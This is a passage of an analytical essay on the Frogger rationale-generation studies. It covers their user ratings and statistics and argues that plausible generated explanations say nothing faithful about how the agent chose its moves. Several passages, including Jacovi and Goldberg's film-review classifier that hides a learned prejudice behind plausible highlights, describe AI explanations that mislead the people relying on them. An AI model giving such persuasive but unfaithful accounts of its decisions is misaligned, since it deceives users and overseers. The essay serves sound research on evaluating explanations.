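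Statements about the future are harder to check. The complete-view samples describe the frog as "going to jump off" under a certain condition, and as intending to make three jumps once the logs line up. The table-based agent chooses one move at a time and has no such intentions. The generator doesn't have a plan either, since its input contains neither the agent's next move nor its own earlier sentences. It could announce a jump in one state and, a move later, explain why the frog stayed where it was. A reader would notice this only by remembering the stated plan and checking whether the frog followed it.

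## Asking people to rate the rationales

The Frogger team ran three studies, with 246 participants in total, in which people judged the sentences its generator produced. It ran the first in 2017 and the other two for the later system, which had no grammar to check the output against.

| | Satisfaction, 2017 | Perception, 2018–19 | Preference, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 53 | 128, in two groups of 64 | 65 |
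| What they compared | Rationales, announcements and numbers | Generated, random and hand-picked human rationales | Focused-view and complete-view rationales |
| Who chose the moves | Apparently a trained agent | Human players | Human players, since the study reused the rationales |
| What they did | Ranked three robots | Rated each rationale on four 5-point scales | Chose between two styles |

The third row matters most for interpreting the results. Both studies asked people about "the agent", but human players had made every move that participants saw in the perception study. The preference study used the same set of rationales, so it almost certainly used the same moves.

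### Three robots and a food supply

For the 2017 study, Ehsan and colleagues asked participants to imagine that they were confined to a protective dome and depended on robots to fetch the food they needed to survive. The robots' route was Frogger with new graphics, including boulders in place of the cars. Three robots made identical moves and differed only in how they expressed themselves:

- Robot A displayed rationales from the neural generator, such as one about waiting patiently for a break in the boulders.
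- Robot B announced its move without a reason, as in "I will move right".
- Robot C displayed only utility values, which are like the entries in the agent's table.

Participants watched six videos, three of the robots succeeding and three of them failing. The researchers used 12 sequences to even out the effects of order. Participants then ranked the robots by how satisfied they were with each one's expressions and explained their ranking in their own words.

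Robot A received the most first places, Robot B the most second places and Robot C the most third places. The researchers used a Friedman test to check whether people's rankings agreed more than they would by chance. With 53 people and three robots, the test statistic would average 2 if everyone ranked at random and would be 106 if everyone gave the same order. It was 45.481 (p < 0.001), so there was a clear common order but also considerable disagreement. In pairwise comparisons, people were more satisfied with the rationales than with the announcements (p = 0.0059), and more satisfied with either than with the numbers (p < 0.001 for both).

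The most informative comparison is between Robots A and B, because both used English but only A gave reasons. Participants' comments suggest that the reasons mattered, since they cited the robot's ability to explain its actions more often than anything else. But they also praised its personality and playfulness. One participant wrote that it "felt like a friend rather than a robot", and another looked forward to its next remark. Some who preferred Robot B found Robot A too talkative. A single satisfaction ranking can't separate how much participants valued the explanations from how much they enjoyed the robot's personality.

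In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) ran a larger study with the same three kinds of robot and asked participants to rank them on five measures instead of one: understandability, confidence, intelligence, friendliness, and willingness to give the robot a second chance after it failed. The participants were 96 students on an AI course and 83 crowdworkers with no background in AI or programming. The students ranked the rationale robot above the announcing robot on all five measures.

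The crowdworkers significantly preferred the rationale robot to the announcing one only on friendliness (p < 0.001). Their preferences on confidence (p = 0.362), second chances (p = 0.083) and understandability (p = 0.187) could have been due to chance, and they showed no preference among the three robots on intelligence. A test on 83 people can miss a modest preference, and when the researchers pooled both groups and all five questions, the odds of a higher rank were 5.5 times as great for the rationale robot as for the announcing one. Still, the rationales were meant for people without technical training, and among them the robot's clearest advantage was that it seemed friendly. Some of its lines were jokes, such as "I'm not just winning at life, I'm biwinning!", which don't explain a move.

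*Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) reports a similar result from an independent experiment in which one robot explained its moves and another only announced them. People saw the explaining robot as more humanlike and lively, but no more competent, intelligent or likeable.

The number-reporting robot was a weak comparison because hardly anyone could understand its output. In the 2024 version, Ehsan and colleagues did not tell participants what the numbers were or which number belonged to which move. In state A of the invented table, the robot would display 55.0, 42.6, −10.0, 48.5 and 48.5 without the column headings. The agent does compare these numbers, so the robot still came closer to a faithful explanation than anything else in the three Frogger studies.

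The students still ranked the number robot as more intelligent than the announcing one (p = 0.011), although they found it less understandable (p = 0.002). One crowdworker judged it intelligent because its output was incomprehensible. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), which discusses the same robots, warns that a system could exploit this trust in numbers by giving manipulated ones as explanations. The result is also a reason for caution about such rankings, since people may rank an explanation highly even if it told them nothing.

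### Rating explanations of human moves

For the perception study, Ehsan and colleagues showed each participant five videos. In each, the frog made one move, and three rationales for it appeared together, identified only by letters:

- The *random* rationale was a sentence picked at random from the players' corpus.
- The *exemplary* rationale was the corpus sentence that three researchers had agreed was the best one for the move.
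- The *candidate* rationale came from the generator. One group of 64 people saw focused-view sentences, and the other group saw complete-view sentences.

Participants rated how much they agreed that each rationale made them confident in the character's ability to do its task (*confidence*), looked like the work of a human (*human-likeness*), adequately justified the action (*adequate justification*), and helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did (*understandability*). The scale ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each participant gave 60 ratings, for a total of 7,680 across all participants, and had to explain the ratings for each set of three.

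The researchers adapted most of these statements from models of technology acceptance, which are meant to predict whether people will adopt a new technology. Understandability, for example, corresponds to "perceived ease of use" in those models. The statements are therefore suited to measuring whether people would accept a system that talks this way, but they were not designed to measure what people had learned about it.

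Published accounts of the study conflict about who made the moves. In their 2018 report, Ehsan and colleagues describe each video as showing an action by "an agent playing Frogger", and Georgia Tech said in a 2019 press release that spectators had watched "the AI agent play". Ehsan and colleagues are more specific in their 2019 paper, where they write that they collected the actions from human players and then fed them into the system to generate rationales.

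If the 2019 account is right, people who agreed that a rationale helped them understand the agent had read an explanation of a human's move, and their confidence in the character's ability came from watching a human play. The generator's task was also easier, because it had learned to explain human moves and the researchers tested it on more human moves. An agent's odd moves, such as the one in state C of the invented table, would have been a harder test.

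In 2017 the researchers kept the test situations out of training, but they do not say that they did the same with these five moves. If the moves came from the same games as the corpus, the generator may have trained on them together with the players' own explanations.

### What the generator beat, and what beat it

Participants rated the sentences from both generators higher than the random ones on all four statements. Ehsan and colleagues report this advantage as b = 1.90 (p < 0.001), a coefficient from a statistical model. It is usually read as meaning that generated sentences scored about 1.9 points higher, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 4. That is a big effect, but the random sentences were a weak baseline. A random sentence from the corpus could be about jumping onto a log while the frog on the screen was standing in traffic. The researchers themselves call the baseline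 low, and say that beating it establishes that the generated rationales "are not nonsensical".

The researchers could have built a stronger baseline from the corpus by picking a random sentence from players who had made the same kind of move in a similar place. Many such sentences would fit well enough, so beating them would have shown that the network does more than match stock remarks to common situations. The most-common-rule baseline in the 2017 accuracy test was of this type, but the perception study had no equivalent.

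Participants were more inclined to agree that the network's sentences looked human-made than that the random ones did, even though human players had spoken every one of the random sentences. People apparently judged whether a sentence came from a human partly by whether it made sense for the move on the screen, so the human-likeness statement overlaps with the one about adequate justification.

The exemplary rationales scored significantly higher than the generated ones. In 2018 Ehsan and colleagues described the generated sentences as "close to matching the upper bound of human rationales", and Georgia Tech called them "a close second". (The press release also states that participants ranked the three rationales, whereas in fact they rated each one separately.)

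"Upper bound" is a generous term for the exemplary sentences, because three researchers chose them and some participants disagreed with the choice. In 2018 Ehsan and colleagues quoted participant P11 as writing that the complete-view rationale suited the situation but the random and exemplary ones did not. In the 2019 version of this remark, only the random rationale is described as unsuitable. The two papers also word a comment by P41 differently, though in both versions P41 prefers the focused-view sentence to the exemplary one. These discrepancies don't affect the averages, but they make the quotations less reliable as evidence.

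### Three sentences on one screen

The researchers included the exemplary sentences partly as a fixed reference point for measuring how far each generator was from good human explanations. But people rated the exemplary sentences lower when they appeared beside complete-view sentences, although the two groups' conditions differed only in the generated sentences. Ehsan and colleagues called this surprising and concluded that participants were probably rating the three rationales relative to each other.

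The other results fit that explanation. Complete-view sentences scored higher than focused-view ones, but the two groups' overall ratings hardly differed (p = 0.79). One would expect this if people gave roughly the same total approval to whatever three sentences they saw, so that when the generated sentence was better, the other two scored lower.

Relative rating probably also increased the generator's lead over the random sentences. Suppose that someone would give a generated sentence 3 points and a random one 2 points if she saw each alone. When she sees both together, the contrast is obvious, and she may give them 4 and 1. She still prefers the same sentence, but the gap has grown from 1 point to 3. The researchers could have avoided this by showing each person only one kind of rationale, but they would have needed more participants.

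Different people rated the two generators, which is another problem with comparing them. Ehsan and colleagues warned in 2018 that this part of the results is suggestive and cannot prove any claims about the two groups.

The statistics also call for some caution. The tests that compare the groups use 1,530 degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent information a test has. If each of 128 people supplies 12 average scores (three rationales on four statements), there are 1,536 averages, just 6 more than that. This suggests that the tests treated all the averages as independent, although each person's 12 scores are surely related. If so, the reported t value of −32.12 for the drop in the exemplary ratings is much too large in magnitude. The paper also gives 2 degrees of freedom for the effect of the four statements, which should have 3. The generator's advantage over random sentences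 is too large for such errors to matter, but the finer comparisons are less secure than their p-values suggest.

### Five moves

Ehsan and colleagues settled on five moves after a trial with 12 people, in which a longer session substantially increased fatigue. The moves were two steps up and one each down, left and right, and they covered the three main parts of the board (the road, the river and the transition between them).

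The perception study tested only five sentences from each generator. Ratings from 64 people are good evidence about those sentences, but much less so about what the generator would write for the thousands of other situations in the game. A generator that wrote nonsense for one move in five would still write five sensible sentences about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The averages over 128 people already look precise, and recruiting more participants would not have helped with this problem. Testing more moves would have helped, and the researchers could have shown different moves to different people without lengthening anyone's session.

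Averaging also hides how much each error matters. Ehsan and colleagues point out that a mistaken rationale at a critical moment may reduce confidence more than the same mistake during a trivial move, and that their ratings weight the two equally.

### The reasons people gave for their ratings

The researchers sorted the participants' written explanations into themes, discussing them until they agreed. They ended up with five qualities of a rationale that influenced the ratings:

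| Theme | A rationale has it if it … | Ratings it influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual accuracy | describes the relevant events in the game correctly | Confidence, justification, understandability |
| Intelligibility | is coherent and mostly free of errors | Confidence, human-likeness |
| Awareness | reflects an understanding of the game's rules | Confidence, justification |
| Relatability | justifies the move in a way that people identify with | Human-likeness, understandability |
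| Strategic detail | reflects planning and foresight | Confidence, human-likeness |

Participants sometimes interpreted the same feature in opposite ways. One thought typos suggested a human author, while another thought a lack of errors did, because a computer would not know what was going on. Some associated forward planning with human thought and others with the rigid logic of a computer. An average human-likeness score therefore combines ratings based on incompatible ideas of what a human sounds like.

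Accuracy did not guarantee a high rating either. One participant marked down rationales for "just stating the obvious", which is a risk for any sentence that only describes what is on the screen. Some people judged understandability by whether they would have given the same reason themselves, so a high rating from them meant that the rationale matched their own view of the move.

These themes are people's accounts of why they rated as they did, so the doubts that Nisbett and Wilson's work raises about the Frogger players' reasons apply here too. A participant who liked the longest sentence might sincerely write that it reflected better planning. The researchers could have tested this by varying one quality at a time, such as by adding foresight to a rationale without changing its length.

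### Focused-view against complete-view

For the preference study, Ehsan and colleagues recruited 65 new people and showed them the two generators' rationales side by side, without random or human sentences. They first asked what the most important difference was, then which style gave more confidence in the agent's ability to do its task. They also asked which style people would want from a companion robot that had just made a mistake, and which from one that had done something unexpected but not wrong.

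| Question | Focused-view | Complete-view | Share for complete-view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 15 | 48 | 76% |
| Failure | 17 | 46 | 73% |
| Unexpected behaviour | 18 | 45 | 71% |

Georgia Tech summed this up as a 3-to-1 margin, which is about right for confidence and a little high for the other two questions. Each row adds up to 63, and the researchers don't explain the two missing participants. The paper also repeats the sentence about mistakes, evidently by accident, where it should give the test result for unexpected behaviour. Neither slip changes the outcome. If the two missing participants had both chosen focused-view, the narrowest result would still have been 45 to 20. A fair coin tossed 63 times would land heads 45 or more times in less than one in a thousand attempts.

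Every participant mentioned the level of detail and clarity as a difference between the styles. Several, who knew nothing about the two networks, said that the complete-view rationales covered the whole scene and the focused-view ones covered the next step. The researchers count this as the first validation of their design, and it is the best evidence in the three studies that they could control the style of the output. Participants found that the complete-view rationales showed more strategic detail and awareness and were more relatable, while the focused-view ones were more intelligible.

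Participants usually preferred detail to readability. One found a complete-view rationale a little harder to read but thought the details made up for it, which may explain why garbled phrases like "the law goes to the right" did so little harm. Of the minority who chose focused-view, some thought a mistake would be easier to trace one step at a time, and one valued sentences that people of any level of education could understand. Ehsan and colleagues suggest that a companion robot could use focused-view for short, routine remarks and switch to complete-view to report failures or surprises.

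That recommendation goes beyond the study, because participants only imagined the failures. The videos showed a frog making five moves, and the questions were about a hypothetical robot. In 2017, people had watched the robots fail. Someone who imagines a mistake may want as much detail as possible, but may feel differently about a long and confident explanation after watching the robot fail.

Length may also explain the preference. In the four pairs of sentences printed in the 2019 paper, the focused-view rationales average 16 words and the complete-view ones 28. A longer explanation has more room for planning and context, but people may also take length itself as a sign of thought. The study did not include long, empty rationales for comparison, so its results don't show whether people preferred the detail or the length.

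### One session and no test

All three studies were single sessions, averaging 46 to 49 minutes in the two later ones. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that the novelty of a talking agent may have affected the ratings, and that only longer use could control for it. The 2017 participant who couldn't wait for the robot's next remark might have tired of it after a week. Longer use would also have helped people notice plans that the frog never carried out, which was hard to do from five separate moves. Participants also couldn't question a rationale or ask for a different one.

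In 2017 Ehsan and colleagues planned to add increasing amounts of error to the rationales to find out how inaccurate they could become before people lost confidence in the agent. The perception study could not find that point because it tested nothing between the generator's real output and sentences about some other moment of the game.

Participants reported how well they thought they understood, but none of the studies tested what they had understood. The researchers could have stopped a video before the frog moved and asked people to predict the move, or described a changed scene and asked what the frog would do there.

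The studies also lacked an explanation that was both readable and accurate about the agent. In the 2017 study, the only accurate explanation was bare numbers, so people had to choose between a fluent sentence and something they could not interpret. A fairer comparison would have used a plain sentence based on the agent's table, for example that going up had scored best in many earlier games and that going right was a close second. The perception and preference studies could not have included such a sentence, because no agent had chosen the moves they used.

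## What the ratings show and what they cannot show

The ratings are good evidence that people found the generated sentences convincing, but no evidence about how the agent chose its moves. This limitation comes from how the system is built, so larger samples and better statistics would not have removed it.

### Why two agents get the same score

The argument has three steps:

1. The generator writes its sentence from the state and the move. It receives nothing from the agent's table, or from whatever else an agent might use to choose.
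2. The rater sees the state and the move on video and reads the sentence. She learns nothing else about the agent.
3. If two agents make the same move in the same state, the generator has the same input for both, and raters have the same material to judge. On average the scores will be equal, however differently the two agents chose.

The same argument as a formula is

p(score | state, move, agent) = Σ p(sentence | state, move) × p(score | state, move, sentence)

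where the sum runs over every sentence that the generator might write. The agent appears on the left and nowhere on the right, so once the state and the move are fixed, changing the agent cannot change the scores.

Suppose a programmer writes a second agent that goes up on every turn and never looks at the board. In state A of the invented table, where the lane ahead is clear, this scripted agent and the table-based agent both go up. The scores below are also invented.

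| | Table-based agent | Scripted agent |
|---|---|---|
| How it chooses | Takes the highest of five entries | Always goes up |
| Move in state A | Up | Up |
| Sentence | "The path in front of me was clear", so moving forward was safe | The same |
| Average score for understandability | 4.2 out of 5 | 4.2 out of 5 |
| Move in state B, with a car directly ahead | Right | Up, into the car |

The sentence is roughly right about the table-based agent's behaviour, since a car directly ahead does keep it from going up. For the scripted agent, it describes the scene correctly but is wrong about everything else. A rater who agrees that the sentence helped her understand why the agent moved is partly right about the table-based agent and mistaken about the scripted one, and she cannot tell from what she is shown which agent she is rating.

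Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, make the same point with a thought experiment. Suppose a system comes with an explanation that is both convincing and faithful. If someone replaces the system with one that works differently but keeps the explanation, users find the explanation as plausible as before, but it is no longer faithful. The paper concludes that the two qualities can vary independently and that one score cannot capture both. In the thought experiment someone deliberately keeps the explanation the same, whereas the Frogger generator automatically gives two agents the same explanation whenever they make the same move. The thought experiment also begins with a faithful explanation, and nobody has established that any Frogger rationale was ever faithful.

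In their 2017 study, Ehsan and colleagues found that satisfaction changed with the wording while the moves stayed the same. If the researchers had kept the wording and the moves but replaced the program behind them, satisfaction would not have changed.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because anyone who understood a model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. This is a little too strong for Frogger, where a rater who had the agent's five numbers could have partly checked a sentence against them. But the raters of the generated sentences did not have the numbers.

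The Frogger generator ignores the agent, which gives it an odd advantage in one kind of faithfulness test. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests assume two models make the same decisions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. The generator can't fail this test because it treats all agents alike if they make the same moves, which is also why its ratings are uninformative. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the assumption without defending it, and game-playing agents give good reason to doubt it. A program of if-then rules could match the table's move in every state of the game while going through quite different steps.

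### What the ratings can pick up

The independence holds only for a fixed state and move, so the ratings can still carry other kinds of information. They clearly vary with contextual accuracy. The participant who complained about an object that was not there added "so I had very low confidence", and another rejected a random sentence because it "doesn't pertain to this situation". The large gap in ratings between generated and random sentences also comes from raters comparing the sentences with the screen.

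Ratings could also expose an agent's behaviour, given enough moves. In state B the scripted agent goes up into a car. The generator would probably explain that move with a sentence about a safe path or the next lane, and raters would see the frog die despite the reassuring rationale. If the two agents make the same move in nine situations out of ten, a sample of five moves would contain no disagreement about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and a sample of fifty would contain none less than 1% of the time (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). The Frogger studies used five moves per session, so they would often miss a difference of this size.

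Seeing more moves would mainly help raters judge whether an agent plays sensibly, not whether its rationales are true. In state C, where the lane ahead is open, the scripted agent goes up and the table-based agent steps to the right because of a gap in its training. The scripted agent would look better there, and its sentence about a clear path would fit the scene and the move, although it never checks the path. The table-based agent would give a reason taken from a human player's sidestep.

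Rationales could still be useful to someone who noticed when they fitted badly. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when a model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. The Frogger generator might work a little like this by accident. A blunder would tend to get a sentence that suits some better move, so a user could learn to treat an ill-fitting sentence as a warning that something was wrong with the move, though she could not learn from the sentence what it was.

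### Objects outside the agent's window

A rationale that explains a move by something outside the agent's input can be shown to be unfaithful without knowing any value in the agent's table. The Q-learning agent looks up its row using only the 7-by-7 window around the frog, which reaches three squares in each direction, while the complete-view generator receives the whole board. If the generator gives a truck five rows away as the reason for a move, its sentence is false about this agent, because moving or deleting the truck would not change the row the agent looks up or the move it chooses.

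Over thousands of training games, distant trucks and logs did affect the table's entries, because they affected what happened to the frog a few moves later. But each entry combines the results of all the games in which the frog's surroundings looked the same, wherever the distant objects were. The table can therefore reflect that logs tend to be late, but not that the log now on the far side of the river is late.

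A focused-view sentence that mentions only nearby objects can be just as unfaithful, because an object inside the window may have had no influence on the choice, as with the cars in state B. Not every complete-view sentence cites something distant, either. The table of published samples has no pictures of the board, so the truck and the late logs might have been within three squares of the frog. Both generators can cite nearby objects that had no influence, but the complete-view generator can also cite distant ones.

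In the preference study, both styles accompanied the same moves by the same frog, so neither agent could have been more prone to mistakes than the other. About three-quarters of the participants nevertheless chose the complete-view style. Participants could tell, as Ehsan and colleagues had hoped, that this style took in more of the scene. The difference came from the generator's input, but several participants credited it to the player. One had more confidence in the complete-view agent because "it thinks about future steps", and considered the focused-view agent "prone to mistakes". Another thought the complete-view version showed "a more thorough understanding of the entire field of play".

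If human players made the moves in the videos, as the 2019 paper reports, they could see the whole screen and may well have stepped aside because of a truck five rows away. The out-of-window objection would then not apply to those videos, and for those five moves the complete-view rationales may even have been closer to the truth than the focused-view ones. Participants who thought they saw foresight may have seen a human player's foresight and mistaken it for the agent's.

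The study therefore also did something like Schuff and colleagues' swap. The questions were about an agent, but human players had made the moves, and the ratings could not reflect the difference. If the table-based agent had made the same five moves, the videos, sentences and average ratings would have been the same. The paper doesn't compare the agent's choices with the players', so it is unknown whether the agent would have made those moves.

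The researchers could have compared each generated sentence with the reason the human player gave for that move. This would have been a rough check on whether the generator was right about the player, though it is doubtful how well players know their own reasons. The check would not have applied to the table-based agent.

### Taking a rationale for a report

The participants' written comments suggest that many of them read the rationales as reports of the agent's thinking. Asked which style they would want from a robot that had made a mistake, one said they needed to "see how [a robot's] mind might be working". Another said they would better understand the steps that led to the mistake and "could then fix a problem within that reasoning". A third wanted "insight into the robot's thinking processes", and a fourth thought knowing the agent's plans would make it possible to catch its mistakes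 in advance.

The Frogger generator could not fulfil any of these hopes. The agent has no plans to announce, and trying to fix its supposed reasoning would be counterproductive. Suppose the table-based agent steps right in state C and the generator explains that it wanted to be more centred. A user might try to make the agent care less about the centre of the board, but the table has no setting for that. Making the agent try going up from state C during training would work, but the explanation gives no hint of this. In 2017 the researchers listed more training among the remedies that an explanation might help an operator choose, along with trying again and reporting a bug to the manufacturer. Here more training is the correct remedy, and the rationale would lead the operator away from it.

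These comments are limited evidence because Ehsan and colleagues chose them to illustrate themes and do not report how many participants thought this way. The questions were also about an imaginary robot, and participants could want to see a robot's mind without believing that a sentence had revealed it. But the remark about fixing the reasoning suggests that belief, because it only makes sense if the rationale describes reasoning that exists.

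The study materials encouraged this reading. The rationales are in the first person and the past tense, and one of the statements to rate was "This rationale helped me understand why the agent behaved as it did". The 2019 paper doesn't mention telling participants that a rationale need not reveal the true decision process. Its discussion uses language similar to the participants'. It attributes the preference for complete-view rationales to their "transparency", and reports that people wanted detail to form a stable mental model of the agent. Ehsan and Riedl later summarized the studies and described videos of an agent acting and "thinking out loud".

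People might have read the sentences this way without any encouragement. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) showed 54 people short animations of traffic seen from above and asked them to explain what a blue car did. The instructions called it a self-driving car for half of the participants and a car for the rest. For each scene, participants were asked separately to describe the car's actions, explain why it took them rather than others to reach its goal, explain how other things in the scene influenced it, and describe changes that would have made it act differently.

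Another 382 people then rated all the explanations except the plain descriptions. They judged how much each one concerned the car's goals, desires or intentions. They also judged how satisfying, complete and detailed it was, and how much it helped in deciding when to trust the car. Perceived purpose predicted both quality and trust better than any other feature measured. Telling the writers that the car drove itself made no detectable difference to how purposeful or how good their explanations seemed. Even when people were asked only to describe the car's actions, 38% of the answers mentioned a purpose, such as waiting to let pedestrians cross.

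The cars were animations that the researchers had designed, so there was no human or machine driver whose reasons an explanation could match. Raters could still tell good explanations from bad ones, but they were judging whether an explanation made sense of the scene. The Frogger raters could judge only that too.

The finding about purpose is weaker than it first appears because the same people rated both purpose and quality, and a rater who likes a sentence may rate it higher on everything. The researchers did control which question each explanation answered, and explanations written in answer to the question about goals did no better than those written in answer to the question about influences. Both did slightly better than descriptions of what would have made the car act differently.

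Explanations such as "if there had been no pedestrians, the car would have driven on" were the least popular in the traffic study. They make a claim about behaviour that someone could check by removing the pedestrians, and Gyevnar and colleagues cite earlier research in which they helped people predict what much simpler algorithms would do. Longer explanations also scored higher, which adds to the suspicion that length itself helped the complete-view rationales in Frogger.

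Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, recall a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel in which people attributed emotions and intentions to animated shapes. They argue that whenever people read an explanation of a program's decision, they similarly supply an intention behind the stated cause, much as "she drank the water because she was thirsty" leads them to imagine a person with wants. Designers control what the program does but not which intentions readers will supply. Jacovi and Goldberg object to the word "rationale" for this reason, though the rationales they have in mind are highlighted words in a text. Ehsan and colleagues had chosen the same word to signal that the agency lies with the reader, but their participants' comments suggest that readers still attribute it to the agent.

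The same problem arises in work more recent than the Frogger studies. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, examine a method from the AI company Anthropic for describing a language model's internal workings. One network turns a set of the model's internal numbers into a few lines of English, and a second network turns the English back into numbers. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can pass this test by containing enough information to identify the numbers, even if its claims about their role in the model are false. The technical paper lists such limitations, but Anthropic's announcement used the phrase "turning Claude's thoughts into text", and news outlets reported that the method revealed what models really think. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator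 would treat the output as testimony.

The comparison is too generous to the Frogger generator. The descriptions in Anthropic's method come from the model's internal numbers, and the developers could sometimes change the model's output by editing a description. In one test, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" made the model end a line of verse with "mouse" about half the time. Editing a Frogger rationale could not change the frog's move, because the agent never receives the rationale. Šekrst and Geld's opening example is a closer comparison. The Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine, had a human player hidden inside, and its showman opened the doors to show audiences the gears. They think this display, a kind of explanation, was the most convincing part of the performance.

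### Is it enough to be convincing?

The Frogger team can fairly answer the charge of misleading people by pointing out that it never promised faithfulness. In both its 2017 and 2019 papers, it recommends other techniques for anyone who needs a more accurate account. The generator is a bit like a sports commentator, who can help a newcomer see why a move was sensible without knowing what the player was thinking.

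But both papers also claim that rationales give some insight into the agent. Under the 2019 definition, rationales "still provide insights about why an agent made a decision". The independence argument limits this insight, because everything in a rationale comes from the state, the move and the remarks of human players. A newcomer may learn a good deal from it about Frogger and how people play it, but she can't learn anything about this agent that she couldn't have learned by watching the frog and asking an experienced player.

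The second defence, from the 2017 paper, is that people accept one another's invented reasons as "some lay insight into the mind of the other". This has some merit, since a person's invented reason usually does reveal something about her, such as what she wants others to think of her or what she would consider a good reason next time. If she says that she avoided a road because of the ice, her friends also have reason to expect her to avoid it on the next icy day, and they can hold her to it. The generator's sentences don't constrain the agent in this way, because it will keep choosing actions from its table whatever the generator produces.

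The best defence of unfaithful rationales is that some settings don't require faithfulness. Ehsan and colleagues mention companion agents, which need to be relatable because their main task is to keep a person company over time. They also point out that reporting a failure in a search-and-rescue mission has different requirements from reporting one in a creative task such as making music. If a sidekick in a video game says it had to dodge a truck, the player wants a lively character, and it hardly matters which numbers the program compared.

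Frogger was also a safe place to start. Ehsan and Riedl argue that testing such systems directly in critical settings would be risky until researchers understand how people react to them. That is a fair reason to study perceptions first, but a weaker one for applying the findings to the rescue robots and self-driving cars that the team used to motivate the work.

In those settings, the objections in Jacovi and Goldberg's two papers are hard to avoid. The first paper describes a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects how the program reasoned. They write that a convincing but false explanation "may be the worst-case scenario". An obviously bad explanation would at least put the judge on guard.

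Jacovi and Goldberg's second paper goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue. People explain things for many purposes, including to teach, to let others check their understanding, to assign blame and to persuade. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that someone reading an AI system's explanation wants to understand the decision, whereas a system built to be plausible is designed to persuade her that the decision was right. When the decision is wrong, the explanation still justifies it, which makes an innocent mistake resemble a lie. If people can follow the steps a model took, they can decide for themselves whether the steps are reasonable.

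One of the paper's invented examples shows how training on human explanations can hide a fault. A program classifies a film review as negative, although the review calls the film interesting and says the reviewer was "disappointed" only that it was so short. The program does this because the film is about Iran, and it learned from its training data to associate that word with negative reviews. It has also learned to highlight the words that people would give as reasons, and people avoid citing a country's name as a reason to dislike something. So it highlights "disappointed", and its users think it simply misread the review and don't see the prejudice.

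The Frogger generator has the same limitation, with less serious consequences. No player ever said "I went right because I have never tried going up from here", so the generator will not produce that rationale, although it is the best explanation of the agent's move in state C.

The disagreement depends largely on what the listener wants the rationale for. When Jacovi and Goldberg argue against plausibility, they assume the listener wants to understand the decision. That is true of an operator deciding whether to trust a rescue robot, but not of someone enjoying a chatty sidekick. Participants in the preference study were asked about a companion robot, which sounds like the sidekick, but they answered like the operator. They said they wanted to find the cause of a mistake and prevent the next one, so a convincing rationale would not have been enough for them.

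Jacovi and Goldberg also accept justifying a decision after the fact, if the system provides a guarantee. They propose a design for text classification in which the program first decides, then selects some words as evidence, and then checks that it reaches the same decision from those words alone. They are willing to call this "rationalization". The selected words may not be everything that mattered, but the reader knows they are enough to produce the decision. The Frogger system has the first two stages but lacks the final check.

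Even if usefulness is the only standard, an explanation that people like may serve them badly. Schuff and colleagues cite a study by Buçinca and others in which people trusted one decision-support system more and rated it as more helpful, but made significantly better decisions with another. In a second study they cite, lay readers of easy scientific arguments were more convinced than readers of difficult ones, and underestimated the limits of their own knowledge. A fluent sentence about a clear path is also very easy to follow, so it may have the same effect. But Schuff and colleagues acknowledge that people will not use an explanation they dislike, however helpful it would be. Plausibility is therefore probably necessary in practice, but it is not sufficient.

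Ehsan and Riedl themselves moved some way towards their critics. In 2020 they described a common impulse in the field to build trust by nudging people to find an explanation plausible and accept it. They wrote that their case study showed this was "certainly a viable route", but asked whether it should be the only one. Since no model is always right, its explanations won't be either, and for a task such as detecting fake news it might be better to provoke reasonable scepticism. They gave the example of radiologists using an AI system to decide which patients' scans to read first, where misplaced trust could mean overlooking an emergency. They left open how to evaluate an explanation that is meant to make people think twice. The rating scales from the Frogger studies would not work, because an explanation that made people doubt the agent would score badly for confidence.

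A year later, *Explainability Pitfalls* gave a name to explanations that unintentionally mislead people. Intention is a sensible way to distinguish these from deliberate manipulation. But the distinction matters little for the Frogger rationales, because someone who tries to fix reasoning the agent never did wastes the same amount of time whether or not anyone meant to mislead them.

### Do convincing explanations tend to be faithful?

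An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, but ratings would still be an imperfect but useful guide if the more convincing explanations were usually also the more faithful ones. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, found a positive relationship between plausibility and faithfulness in language models that answer a question and then explain their answer.

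Their measure of faithfulness uses activation patching. The researchers run a model on a question, and then on an altered version that should change the answer. During the altered run, they copy in one piece of the model's internal state from the original run and measure how far this restores the original answer. They repeat this for every position in the text and every layer of the network to map which internal states matter to the answer, and make a second map for the explanation in the same way. They reason that a faithful explanation should depend on the same internal states as the answer, so the faithfulness score is the similarity between the two maps, from −1 to 1.

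Yeo and colleagues applied this to six versions of Google's Gemma 2 language model, in three sizes, each with and without extra training to follow instructions. To measure plausibility, they had GPT-4o, another language model, grade each explanation on six criteria, such as clarity and sufficient detail. On both tasks they compared, models with more plausible explanations also had higher faithfulness scores. The relationship was stronger for spotting statements that contradict common sense than for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

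They urge caution because the sample is only six models, but the comparison is also limited because it is between models. Larger models and those with the extra training tended to do better on both measures, which is enough to produce a correlation. A user reading a rationale would need to know whether the more convincing of two explanations from the same model is the more faithful one, and the correlation doesn't show that.

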